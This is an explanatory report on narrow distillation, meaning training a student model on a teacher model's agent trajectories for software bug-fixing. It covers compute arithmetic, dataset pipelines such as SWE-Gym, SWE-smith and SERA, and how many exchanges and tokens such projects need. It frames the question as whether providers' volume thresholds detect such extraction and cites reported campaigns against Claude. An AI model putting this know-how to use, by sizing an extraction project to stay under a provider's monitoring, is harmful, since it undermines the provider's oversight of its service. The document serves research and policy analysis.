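# Distilling a single skill: how much teacher output it takes to transfer coding, mathematical, tool-use or hacking ability, and whether volume thresholds notice

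## What is narrow distillation, and how is its size measured?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives the example of Gemini Flash, a series of fast, cheap models that Google distils from its larger Gemini models. Outsiders do it too, by paying for access to a company's model and saving its replies.

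In narrow distillation, the developer wants the student to improve at only one skill, such as fixing software, solving mathematics problems, using tools or finding security holes, and so collects teacher output on that skill.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the text so far. The software around it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of general text. Two kinds of further training matter for distillation. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce examples of good answers, token by token. In reinforcement learning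 (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task and training makes the successful ones more likely, which requires a way to recognise good answers but not a supply of them.

### From probabilities to text to grades

The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which covered image and speech recognition. An image classifier gives a probability to every label, and the probabilities of the wrong labels contain information about which things look alike. For example, it might give a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot. A student trained only on the correct labels doesn't get this information, so Hinton and colleagues trained theirs to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller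 network made 146 when trained the usual way and 74 when it also had the large network's probabilities as a target.

For language models the quantity that training reduces is

loss = −Σ q(a) · log p(a),

where the sum runs over every token *a* in the vocabulary, *p* is the student's probability for that token and *q* is the teacher's. Ordinary training uses the same formula, with *q* equal to 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the others.

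Kim and Rush (2016) made today's practice possible with *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They were compressing translation systems and wanted the student to match the teacher over whole sentences. Doing this exactly would mean summing over every sentence the teacher could generate, which is computationally infeasible. Instead, they used the teacher to generate one high-scoring translation of each sentence and trained the student on that. A much smaller student roughly matched its teacher and ran ten times faster, even though the chosen translations held little of the teacher's probability (1.3% on average for German to English).

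The last step of their method is plain training on text, which does not require access to the teacher's probabilities. Anyone who can get the text can do it, including a customer who sees only the teacher's replies. It is also simpler to organise. If a developer matches probabilities during training, the teacher has to run repeatedly alongside the student, as *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) points out, whereas teacher-written text has to be produced only once.

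Researchers still use probability matching. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) used it to pretrain students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on as many as 512 billion tokens. They found that distillation beats ordinary pretraining only up to a certain amount of computation, which grows with the size of the student, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. They also found that a stronger teacher sometimes produces a worse student. Those students started untrained and had to learn the language as well as everything expressed in it. A narrow project normally starts from a pretrained student, and for that reason alone its datasets should be much smaller.

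The term "distillation" has recently broadened. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) includes the use of a strong model as a judge or verifier in RL, where the student makes the attempts and the teacher scores them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reports that some requests it traced to the Chinese company DeepSeek had its Claude models grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could serve as the reward. A grade may be only a few tokens long, and the student learns from text it wrote itself, so the amount of teacher-written text would be a poor measure of how much the teacher had contributed.

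### One skill, or whatever people ask

Suppose a developer wants a student that can fix software bugs, and gathers a thousand bug reports from public projects. One might report that a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The teacher works on each bug as an agent, which requires a scaffold, a program that gives the model its tools and files, runs its commands and returns the results. The record of an attempt, including the reasoning, the commands and their results, is called a trajectory. Many attempts fail, so the developer can run the project's tests on each one and keep only those that pass, which is called rejection sampling. The developer then fine-tunes the student on the remaining trajectories, all of which are bug fixes.

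A broad dataset looks different. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, silently passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One customer was building an internal system for a state-owned company, and another wanted surveillance footage analysed. Because nobody chose the subjects, a dataset of this kind samples everything users want, in roughly the proportions they want it.

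"Narrow" describes the training data, and the effect on the student may be wider. In an early test, Hinton and colleagues trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for images of 7s and 8s only, then tested it on all ten digits. It got 47.3% wrong, probably mostly because it labelled too many images 7 or 8. After they corrected its bias towards those two labels, the error fell to 13.2%, though the student had never trained on an image of the other eight digits. The teacher's probabilities for 7s and 8s evidently contained a good deal of information about the other digits. The result does not carry over directly to language models that train on text alone, because they don't receive these probabilities.

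The student's ability before training also matters. A small dataset may work by elicitation, which means getting a model to use ability it already has, or by acquisition, which means giving it ability it lacked. A benchmark score can rise by the same amount either way. But if the successes with small datasets are mostly elicitation, they provide little evidence of how much data it takes to teach a student something new.

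### Examples, exchanges, tokens and FLOP

People report the size of a distillation project in four units. Researchers tend to count examples, which for agents are trajectories. Companies that detect distillation on their services count exchanges, each consisting of one request to the model and its reply. The other two units are tokens, which measure the amount of text, and FLOP, which measure computation. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

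In the earlier bug-fixing project, using invented round numbers, the developer ends up with 1,000 good trajectories of 50 exchanges each, and each exchange adds 1,000 tokens to the record. Each trajectory is 50,000 tokens long, so the training set holds 50 million tokens. Some of those tokens are file contents and error messages, which the teacher read but did not write. If only one attempt in four passed the tests, the teacher made 4,000 attempts, and its provider saw 200,000 exchanges.

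The provider would count even more tokens, because an agent usually sends the whole record so far with every request. The first exchange covers 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 50,000, so one attempt totals 1.275 million tokens and 4,000 attempts total 5.1 billion. The same project can therefore be correctly described as 1,000 examples, 200,000 exchanges, 50 million tokens or 5.1 billion tokens.

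Attempts, tokens and exchanges can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate, because the length of the work varies so much. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a public ranking, lists the average number of tokens each model used per task on a set of 500 software problems. With the same simple scaffold, the averages range from about 81,000 tokens for Command A to 5.9 million for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so 500 attempts could mean about 40 million tokens or 3 billion. The number of exchanges doesn't show how many tasks were attempted, either. Anthropic put DeepSeek's campaign at over 150,000 exchanges, which might be 150,000 separate questions or 3,000 attempts of 50 exchanges each.

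FLOP at least do not depend on how anyone divides up the text. Two rules of thumb cover most purposes, and both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

- running a model costs about 2 × active parameters × tokens;
- training a model costs about 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training needs that same forward pass and then a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6. The word "active" matters because many current models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and only that fraction costs anything. (The same correction applies in training.)

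Now give the teacher 100 billion active parameters. Over 4,000 attempts it processes 200 million tokens, provided that the server stores its intermediate results and does not work through the old text again at each exchange. Then

2 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10⁸ = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

This is the generation compute, the cost of producing the data with the failed attempts included. If the server did process the old text afresh each time, the figure would be about 25 times higher. Let the student have 10 billion parameters, all of them active, and train once through the 50 million tokens that survived:

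6 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁷ = 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

In this example, producing the data takes about thirteen times as much compute as training on it, so counting only the training leaves out most of the total. Pretraining the same student on 10 trillion tokens of general text would take 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 14,000 times as much as data production and training combined.

The rules can underestimate the compute that agents use. Kaplan and colleagues left out a term that grows with the length of the text in view, which was reasonable for models that processed 1,024 tokens at a time. By their formula, that term equals the one they kept when the number of tokens in view is twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). For a width of 5,000, that happens at 60,000 tokens, which an agent can easily reach, and the actual compute per token is then double the estimate.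 *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses the factor of six but includes a term for length. A twofold error hardly matters when the gap is 14,000-fold, but it could matter for a project close to a legal limit.

### Measuring the skill

The student's gain also has to be measured, and for coding the usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (reports of bugs or missing features) from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes scoring with two sets of tests that the agent never sees. The first set fails on the original code and should pass after a correct edit. The second set already passes and should still pass afterward, to check that the edit broke nothing else. An issue counts as resolved only if both sets pass, and an agent's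 resolve rate is the share of issues it resolves.

"Verified" means that people checked the issues. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 issues from an older and larger benchmark, with three developers reviewing each issue. They rejected 68.3%, mostly because the description was too vague or the tests would reject a valid repair. The new benchmark contains 500 of the remaining issues, and GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of them. SWE-gym and SWE-smith are collections of similar tasks that researchers built for training agents.

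Both the model and the scaffold affect the score. On another subset of the older benchmark, GPT-4 resolved from 2.7% to 28.3% of issues depending on the scaffold. A higher resolve rate after distillation is therefore weak evidence that distillation helped the student, unless the scaffold stayed the same.

SWE-bench Verified is no longer a useful test of the best models. Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on 1 September 2026 and no longer runs new models on the benchmark. OpenAI stopped using it earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 issues that one of its models often failed, and 59.4% of them had serious faults in the tests or the description. That is about 82 issues, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that hasn't seen the answers should score no higher than around 84%. Scores in the nineties suggest that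 models saw some of the answers in training, and OpenAI found direct evidence of this when several leading models, given hints, recited details of the original fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" and uses only 484 of the 500 issues, so testers don't all score models on the same set.

If a student saw some test answers in pretraining, this distorts measurements of distillation less, because they compare the same student before and after training, and it had already seen the answers both times. Fine-tuning might still make the student better at retrieving the answers it remembers, which could account for part of a measured gain.

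### The claim

A volume threshold is a rule or alarm triggered by quantity, regardless of content. A law or proposed treaty can set one in FLOP, and a provider's monitoring can set one in tokens or requests. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that, in its own research, distillation gave significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns it had caught. Those campaigns ranged from 400,000 to 151 million exchanges, and Anthropic didn't publish a figure for its own research, so "fewer" could cover a wide range. Two months earlier, Sokhansanj had complained that nobody knew how much distillation contributes to dangerous capabilities.

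The claim under test is that transferring one skill takes far less teacher output than transferring general ability, so little that limits based on quantity don't detect it. This claim goes further than Anthropic's remark.

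## How is an agent's work turned into training data?

Before a teacher can try to fix any bugs, a developer has to get a project's code running and find or create bugs, along with tests that expose them. After rejection sampling and fine-tuning, the developer tests the student on bugs from other projects. Two academic teams publicly carried out all of these steps, one with SWE-Gym in December 2024 and the other with SWE-smith in April 2025. Later student models score higher, but both teams described their methods in detail, including how many attempts they threw away.

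A real bug from *SWE-rebench* (2025), a collection of such tasks, can serve as an example. A user of a Python library reported a fault in a function that plots electrical impedance. The function computes

z₀ · (1 + y) / (1 − y),

which means dividing by zero if y is exactly 1. An earlier line should prevent this by finding every y that equals 1 and making it very slightly larger. But that line looks for 1s in another variable, x, so it changes the wrong values. The user also suggested the fix, which is to replace x with y there and in the next line, which has the same mistake.

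### Getting the code to run

Nobody can check a fix unless the project runs, and old code often won't run on a new machine because the packages it depends on have changed or disappeared. For SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified comes, collecting candidate bugs took one week and getting their code to run took ten, according to *Introducing SWE-smith* (2025), a blog post by the main maintainer of SWE-bench's public ranking. A single bug could take 45 minutes even when things went well. The result is a Docker image, a packaged copy of the code and everything it needs, which behaves the same on any computer.

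The tests usually come from the project's history. When programmers fix a bug, they submit a pull request (a proposed change to the code), which often includes a new test. For the plotting bug, a test could call the function with y = 1 and check that the answer is finite. The bug can become a task only if the test fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code, as in SWE-bench Verified.

Pan, Wang and colleagues built SWE-Gym this way (*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, 2025). They extracted 64,689 issues from 358 Python repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history), but prepared environments for only 11 of the repositories, none of which are in SWE-bench. They spent about 200 hours preparing these environments and ended up with 2,438 tasks, whose images take up 6 terabytes. Automating the setup saves this labour but loses most of the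 bugs. The cloud company Nebius started with about 640,000 pull requests, filtered them down to about 110,000 and ran one standard installation script on all of those, but only 6,411 worked (*Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*).

### The teacher's attempts

The teacher receives the bug report and the broken code, but not the human fix. At each step it writes a thought and an action, and the action's output is added to the record. SWE-agent, the scaffold behind SWE-smith, gives the model a command line, a file editor and a command that submits the finished work.

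*SWE-rebench* includes the start of GPT-4.1's attempt at the plotting bug. The instructions suggest exploring the code first, then writing a script that triggers the error, editing the source and running the script again. A short successful run in *R2E-Gym* (2025) follows the same course in six steps: two to explore the code, two to write and run a script that reproduces the bug, one to make the fix and one to check it. According to *SWE-agent* (2024), agents spend most of their opening steps reproducing the bug and finding the right file. For the plotting bug, a few lines of code with y set to 1 would trigger the division by zero, and a search for the function's name would lead to the two faulty lines. Changing them might take a single step, and the rest of the record would be searching and checking.

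This makes the records much longer than the fixes. Successful records in SWE-Gym average about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens. Half are under 16,000 tokens, and the longest has 81,000. In SWE-smith's final training set, the average record contains 29 actions.

Most attempts fail. On 230 of the easier SWE-Gym tasks, with the same limit on turns, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 67 and GPT-4o solved 19. Pan and colleagues ran GPT-4o many more times, at different settings and on the full set of tasks, and finished with 491 successful records, 424 of them from GPT-4o, and 5,557 failed ones. Going by average lengths, the failures total about 96 million tokens and the successes 9 million. The student trained only on the successes, which make up less than a tenth of the text.

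Nebius published 80,036 records, of which 13,389 (17%) solved the issue. The failures averaged 58 steps and the successes 31. The agent ran out of room for more text in 30% of the failures, and it opened at least one of the files that needed changing in only 40% of them. The records came mostly from open-weight models (models anyone can download) that Nebius had fine-tuned itself, so they illustrate rejection sampling but not distillation from a stronger teacher.

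### What the tests can't filter

Rejection sampling favours easy tasks because the teacher solves them more often, so they contribute more records. SWE-Gym's 491 successes cover only 294 tasks. One remedy is to limit the number of records per task. Pan and colleagues tried this with a student of 7 billion parameters (7B) that trained on its own successes. On a benchmark of 300 issues, the student resolved 9.7% after training on 62 records, with at most two per task, and 9.3% after training on all 172. The difference is about one issue, so the limit shrank the dataset without clearly improving the student.

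Another problem is that the tests judge only the final code. An agent might open ten irrelevant files, break something, repair it and still pass. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that the student is trained to imitate every step in a retained record, including the bad ones. Nebius therefore removed successful records that contained syntax errors, failed steps or edits to the wrong files. If an agent in a failed attempt had found the right file or reproduced the bug before going wrong, Nebius kept the record up to that point. With all these changes, the resolve rate in its experiment rose from 48% to 60%, but each test set had only 50 issues, so the gain was about six issues.

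### Training on the agent's own steps

Once the developer has chosen the records, the student trains on them by supervised fine-tuning. But a record mixes text from the teacher with text from the computer, and the student needs to learn only the first kind. If *d* is the bug report, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the agent's steps, and *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on are the outputs that came back, the standard quantity to reduce is

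loss = −Σ log p(aₜ | d, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the agent's steps. The student reads the outputs before predicting each step, but training doesn't score it on predicting the outputs themselves. In the plotting example, it would learn to write the search command, the test script and the edit, but not to recite the contents of the file it opened. *SWE-Master* (2026) leaves out the outputs for this reason, to make the student concentrate on reasoning and acting.

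*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) questions this practice. It trains the model to predict command outputs as well as the agent's steps, and gives both the same weight. Predicting an output requires anticipating the command's effects, which is useful to learn. The outputs are already in the record, so a student could learn more from it without any more writing by the teacher.

The format of the records can determine whether training works. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) collected records from teachers that called tools through a special interface, while their student had to mark its thoughts and actions with tags in plain text. Training directly on the teachers' records didn't work, so they first converted every record to the student's format.

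### What 491 records did

Pan and colleagues' student was the 32B version of Qwen 2.5 Coder, a programming model from Alibaba. In a scaffold called OpenHands, it resolved 7.0% of SWE-bench Verified before training and 20.6% afterwards. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues chosen to be cheaper to run, it went from 3.0% to 15.3%. On Verified, the 14B version rose from 4.0% to 16.4% and the 7B version from 1.8% to 10.6%.

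Since the scaffold stayed the same, the training raised these scores, but the untrained student's score also depended heavily on the scaffold. Pan and colleagues ran the untrained 32B model in MoatlessTools, which leads a model through fixed stages and leaves it much less to plan. There it resolved 19.0% of Lite, more than the trained model resolved in OpenHands. The model could evidently fix many of these bugs already, and much of what it learned from the 491 records was probably how to work in a freer scaffold. Training also reduced the share of Verified attempts in which the 32B model repeated the same action three times in a row, from 29.4% to 23.8%.

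The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 32.0% on Verified. This comes from adding a verifier, a second model that reads a finished attempt and estimates whether it succeeded. Pan and colleagues trained it on 2,636 records from both the teachers and the student, half successful and half failed, with the tests providing the labels. The verifier answers yes or no, and its score for an attempt is

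r = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

The student then makes 16 attempts at each issue, and the system submits the one the verifier scores highest. The verifier has no access to the benchmark's hidden tests. The resolve rate is 20.6% with one attempt, 29.8% with eight, and 32.0% with sixteen. At least one of the sixteen attempts was correct in 42.8% of issues, so a perfect verifier would have reached that figure.

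The result rises from 20.6% to 32.0% because the student gets sixteen tries and the verifier picks one, not because the student is better at fixing bugs. The verifier needs examples of failure, so failed attempts become useful training data. It also needs examples of the student's own work. When Pan and colleagues trained it only on records from Claude and GPT-4o, the result levelled off at about 22%. A more recent verifier, in *SWE-Critix* (2026), learns to write out its reasoning before it gives a judgement.

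### Breaking code on purpose

Preparing environments for SWE-Gym took about 200 hours and covered only 11 repositories. SWE-smith requires much less work per task because a developer can get a project's latest version running once and then introduce hundreds of different bugs into it, instead of restoring an old version for each bug. This is possible because, as *Introducing SWE-smith* explains, most code from old pull requests is still in the latest version.

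Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet install each repository and run its tests, at an average cost of $0.72. They then spent about seven minutes per repository reading what it had done. They covered 128 repositories, none of them in SWE-bench, and made 50,137 tasks with about 20 hours of human labour. All the tasks from a repository share one image, so the images take up 295 gigabytes, about a twentieth of SWE-Gym's total for twenty times as many tasks.

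They made bugs in five ways:

- A model receives a working function and instructions to put a subtle bug in it. Given the correct plotting function, it could recreate the original mistake by writing x for y.
- A model sees only a function's name, inputs and description, along with the rest of the file, and writes the function again. Nobody asks for a bug, but the new version is often wrong.
- A program makes random changes, such as deleting a loop or swapping the two branches of a condition. In *SWE smith cpp*, a set of C++ tasks in the same format, one such change makes a line subtract the lengths of pieces of text when it should add them.
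- A model undoes an old pull request in the current code, which brings back the problem it solved. A program usually can't do this because the relevant lines have moved.
- A program combines several bugs that already work into one harder task.

A candidate becomes a task only if it breaks at least one test that passed before, and half of all candidates did. The table gives the yield of each method. For four of the methods, it also gives the score of a 7B student that Yang and colleagues trained on 507 records from that method.

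| Method | Candidates | Tasks | Yield | Cost per candidate | Student on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model adds a bug | 31,950 | 17,887 | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 5.7% |
| Model rewrites a function | 11,908 | 4,173 | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 8.8% |
| Random changes | 38,866 | 15,641 | 40.2% | 0 | 8.6% |
| Model undoes a pull request | 6,934 | 2,344 | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 9.2% |
| Combined bugs | 10,416 | 10,092 | 96.9% | 0 | – |

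Some of the random changes rarely break a test. Shuffling the order of the functions in a class did so in only 47 of 2,504 cases, while swapping the branches of a condition did so about half the time. Combined bugs often break a test because each part has already broken one.

Each task also needs a bug report, which a model writes from the change that caused the bug, a failing test and the test's output. The model has instructions not to reveal the cause. One report in *swe smith 100 v2*, a set of these tasks that a user posted online, describes a cipher in a PDF library whose output doesn't match known values, and includes code that demonstrates the mismatch.

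The whole dataset cost about $1,360, or less than 3 cents per task, but that paid for reports on only about 10,000 of the bugs. The more useful methods cost more. Only about a third of rewritten functions break a test, so each usable one costs about 11 cents, plus 2.5 cents for the report. Having a strong model attempt the task costs far more, which Pan and colleagues estimate at a dollar or more.

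### From 17,906 attempts to 5,016 records

Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that they ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 20,000 tasks, but their detailed count is 17,906 attempts at 8,686 different tasks, with some attempts made by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. Each attempt could take up to 75 steps and cost up to $2. The teachers succeeded in 6,457 attempts, or 36%. Yang and colleagues discarded the 11,449 failures, kept at most three successes per task, and did some other minor filtering, which left 5,016 attempts.

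Under the spending limit, all these attempts together cost at most about $36,000, or $7 for each record kept. If the discarded attempts were about as long as the kept ones, at 29 actions each, the teachers' providers would have seen roughly 520,000 exchanges.

The student was again the 32B Qwen 2.5 Coder. It reached 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt per issue, a gain of 33.4 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the teacher, scored 58.2% in the same scaffold, so training closed about two-thirds of the gap. On issues that both resolved, the student needed about as many steps as the teacher (24.8 against 25.6), but it was much worse than the teacher at recovering when it got stuck. In more than a quarter of its attempts, it issued the same kind of command at least ten times in a row, most often to view another part of a file. The teacher did this in fewer than 4% of its attempts.

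SWE-smith's student scored almost twice as high as SWE-Gym's, but it had ten times as many records, a newer teacher and a different scaffold. To make the comparison fairer, Yang and colleagues trained a student on 500 records from the older teachers. It scored 28.2%, against 20.6% for SWE-Gym's student, which had 491 records. The comparison was still uneven, because most of SWE-Gym's records came from GPT-4o, most of the 500 came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the scaffolds differed. The result suggests that artificial bugs aren't much worse than real ones as training tasks, but it doesn't prove that they're better.

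### What makes a record useful

Both teams found that more records helped. Pan and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of their 491 records, and the 32B student was still improving with the full set. In SWE-smith, ten times as many records and a newer teacher raised the 32B student's score from 28.2% to 40.2%.

The type of bug mattered too, but the table's scores for rewritten functions, random changes and undone pull requests differ by at most 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error of about 1.7 points on each. Bugs that a model added on request scored clearly worse. They had the highest yield of any single-bug method and make up more than a third of SWE-smith's tasks, but only 11 of the 5,016 training records.

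Drawing records from more repositories also helped. Yang and colleagues trained students on 700 records from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories, and the score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories, so each doubling added about the same amount. They also trained a 7B student on 700 records from SymPy alone. It resolved 21.2% of 22 SymPy issues, compared with 13.6% for one whose 700 records came from 100 repositories, a difference of fewer than two issues.

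Training on harder tasks did not produce better students: those trained on 500 records at one of four difficulty levels scored between 10.8% and 13.6%, with no clear trend. The teacher solved 58.6% of the easy tasks and 17.0% of the hard ones, so collecting 500 records takes about 850 attempts on easy tasks and 2,900 on hard ones. If harder tasks are generally no better for training, a developer can save much teacher output by choosing easy ones.

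What the bug report contained changed what the student learned to do. When the report included the code of a failing test, the teacher solved more tasks but often skipped writing its own script to reproduce the bug. Students trained on records of that work often skipped this step too. They tried to reproduce the bug in 127 of 500 benchmark issues, compared with 379 for students trained on ordinary reports. Only 259 training records were needed to produce this change in behaviour. Their resolve rate was 7.3%, against 7.7% for the students trained on ordinary reports, a difference well within the margin of error.

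### What comes from the teacher

In a record, the file contents, error messages and script outputs come from the environment, and the tests determine whether the attempt succeeded. Human programmers wrote the projects and tests, and for SWE-Gym they also wrote the bugs and the bug reports. The teacher decides what to do at each step and gives its reasoning.

These decisions are hard to find elsewhere, because GitHub has a huge number of finished fixes but few records of the searching that led to them. Yang and colleagues briefly tried to reconstruct agent records from projects' edit histories, and failed. Other teams trained on finished fixes without running any code, but used far more of them. SWE-fixer, a 72B student, had 110,000 training examples and reached 32.8% on Verified. SWE-RL, a 70B model, drew on 11 million pull requests, with a reward for resembling the human fix, and reached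 41.0%. SWE-smith's smaller student came within a point of SWE-RL's score using 5,016 records. The scaffolds and training methods also differed, so these figures don't show how many fixes are worth one record, but the difference in the amount of data is very large.

A student can also use the environment and tests to practise without a teacher, by attempting the tasks and training on its own successes. When Pan and colleagues added 868 of the student's own successful records to the 491 from the teachers, its score on Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. In MoatlessTools, where the student had less to plan, two rounds of practice raised the 7B model's score from 7.0% to 10.0%, but the 32B model's only from 19.0% to 19.7%. Nebius, whose records came mostly from its own fine-tuned models, raised a 72B model's score from 14.8% to 19.2% on 50 issues. All of these gains are smaller than those from a teacher's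 records, though Pan and colleagues thought that better RL methods or a stronger starting model might change that.

The environments and tests only have to be built once. Both teams released their tasks, so the next developer only has to pay for the teacher's attempts. They also released the records, and a developer who trains on those sends the teacher no requests.

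## How much teacher output does a coding skill take?

SWE-smith's student resolved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training on 5,016 trajectories. In 2026, students of about the same size scored above 60%, with newer teachers and usually far more data. The training sets published that year range from about 1,800 to 207,489 trajectories.

### The 2026 datasets

*SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) trained students on 3,700 trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. Liang and colleagues searched 102,582 candidate pull requests and found 2,308 that repaired at least one test and broke none. The teachers could submit a fix only after editing the code and running a test. Some trajectories include a failed test before the final repair, so the students also saw examples of recovery. Liang and colleagues report that the students scored higher than students trained on other datasets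 with at least as many trajectories.

*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that needs no tests. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn 6 million pull requests into 100,000 tasks, called Scale-SWE. DeepSeek-V3.2 then attempted 25,000 of the tasks five times each, and 71,498 attempts passed the tests. The largest set is NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, which has 207,489 trajectories in nine programming languages (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-SWE-TRACES*).

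In *SWE-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) downloaded 67,074 trajectories that Nebius had published, rather than generating their own, and studied which of the 32,161 successful ones were worth training on. *From Patches to Trajectories* reused the tasks in SWE-Gym and got more out of them.

In the table, "30B-A3B" means that a model has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them on each token.

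| Study | Student | Teacher | Trajectories | Tokens | Cost | Score on Verified, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Patches to Trajectories* | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 1,800 | 0.12 billion | 226 GPU-hours | 7.0 → 50.4 |
| Liang and colleagues (SWE-Next) | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and 14B | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5-mini | 3,700 | – | – | – |
| Shen and colleagues (SERA) | Qwen 3 32B | GLM-4.5-Air | 16,000 | up to 0.52 billion | $1,469 to $2,987 | 24.4 → 46.6 |
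| Shen and colleagues (SERA) | Qwen 3 32B | GLM-4.6 | 25,224 | up to 0.83 billion | about $4,300 | 24.4 → 49.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues (SWE-Prime) | Qwen3 30B-A3B Instruct | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 32,161 | – | – | 25.2 → 36.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues (Scale-SWE) | Qwen3 30B-A3B Instruct | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71,498 | 3.5 billion | – | 22.0 → 64.0 |
| Ahmad and colleagues (Open-SWE-Traces) | Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B | MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.5-122B | 207,489 | 4.9 billion, teachers' text only | – | 50.0 → 61.7 |
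| SWE-Master | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | – | – | – | – | 61.4 after RL |

SWE-Gym's developers measured the 7.0% in the top row on the same untrained student in the same scaffold. SWE-Master's score, which Ahmad and colleagues list, comes after RL, so the teacher's trajectories account for only part of it. Ahmad and colleagues' own student scored 61.7% in a version of SWE-agent. But they measured the untrained model's 50.0% in a version of OpenHands, where the trained student scored 60.2%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, training raised the same student's score from 28.4% to 36.8%.

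The 4.9 billion tokens is an estimate from the average number of turns and tokens in each part of the dataset. The same method gives about 18 million teacher turns (exchanges with the model), or 87 per trajectory. Ahmad and colleagues report higher totals of 6.8 billion tokens and 25 million turns. Those totals imply about 287,000 trajectories, so they probably include attempts that the filters later removed.

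### SERA: two attempts and no tests

Shen and colleagues wanted to train agents on private code, which often has few tests. In their method, the teacher works on each task twice.

For the first attempt, a program picks a random function from a working project and tells the teacher that the function has a certain type of bug, drawn from a list of 51 types, although nobody planted one. The teacher explores the code and makes a change that fits the description, often by tidying the structure or improving the documentation. It then judges whether its change matches the request, and about 2% of attempts fail this check. The teacher uses the record of the attempt to write a description of the change in the style of a pull request.

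For the second attempt, the teacher sees the original code and the description, but not the change itself, and tries to make the same change. A program then compares the two results line by line. If *P*₁ is the set of lines changed in the first attempt and *P*₂ the set changed in the second, the score is

r = |P₁ ∩ P₂| / |P₁|.

If the first attempt changed ten lines and the second reproduced six of them, r is 0.6. Shen and colleagues call this soft verification, because it never runs the code.

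They then found that, with up to 7,400 training trajectories, the check made little difference and wrong fixes were about as useful as right ones. Students trained only on second attempts with r = 1 scored about the same as students whose data had no minimum r, at every size in that range. Students trained on first attempts, which have nothing to check against, also did about as well. The difference was close to statistically significant (p = 0.066), and Shen and colleagues think that correct code may start to matter once a student has learned to navigate a project.

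The teacher's reasoning mattered far more. The student scored 41.0% when trained on 4,200 trajectories. When Shen and colleagues deleted the reasoning from the same trajectories and left only the commands, the student scored 23.0%, slightly less than the untrained model.

If failed attempts are usable, a developer needs fewer attempts to build a dataset of a given size. SERA still discarded many that were too long, because the student could train on only about 32,000 tokens at a time. Cutting long trajectories short worked well if most of each one was kept. With 3,000 trajectories, the student scored 43.0% when the cuts were small and 37.5% when Shen and colleagues picked long trajectories at random and cut them to fit. GLM-4.6 made about 36,000 second attempts, and 25,224 of them went into the final training set.

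### What the money buys

To estimate costs, Shen and colleagues counted the tokens in 100 SWE-smith trajectories and scaled the counts to a trajectory length of 32,000 tokens. An average trajectory took 35 requests. The teacher wrote 7,700 of the 32,000 tokens, and its tools produced the rest. Since every request includes the whole record so far, the server also processed about 749,000 tokens repeated from earlier requests. These repeated tokens made up 96% of the tokens billed and were charged at a reduced price.

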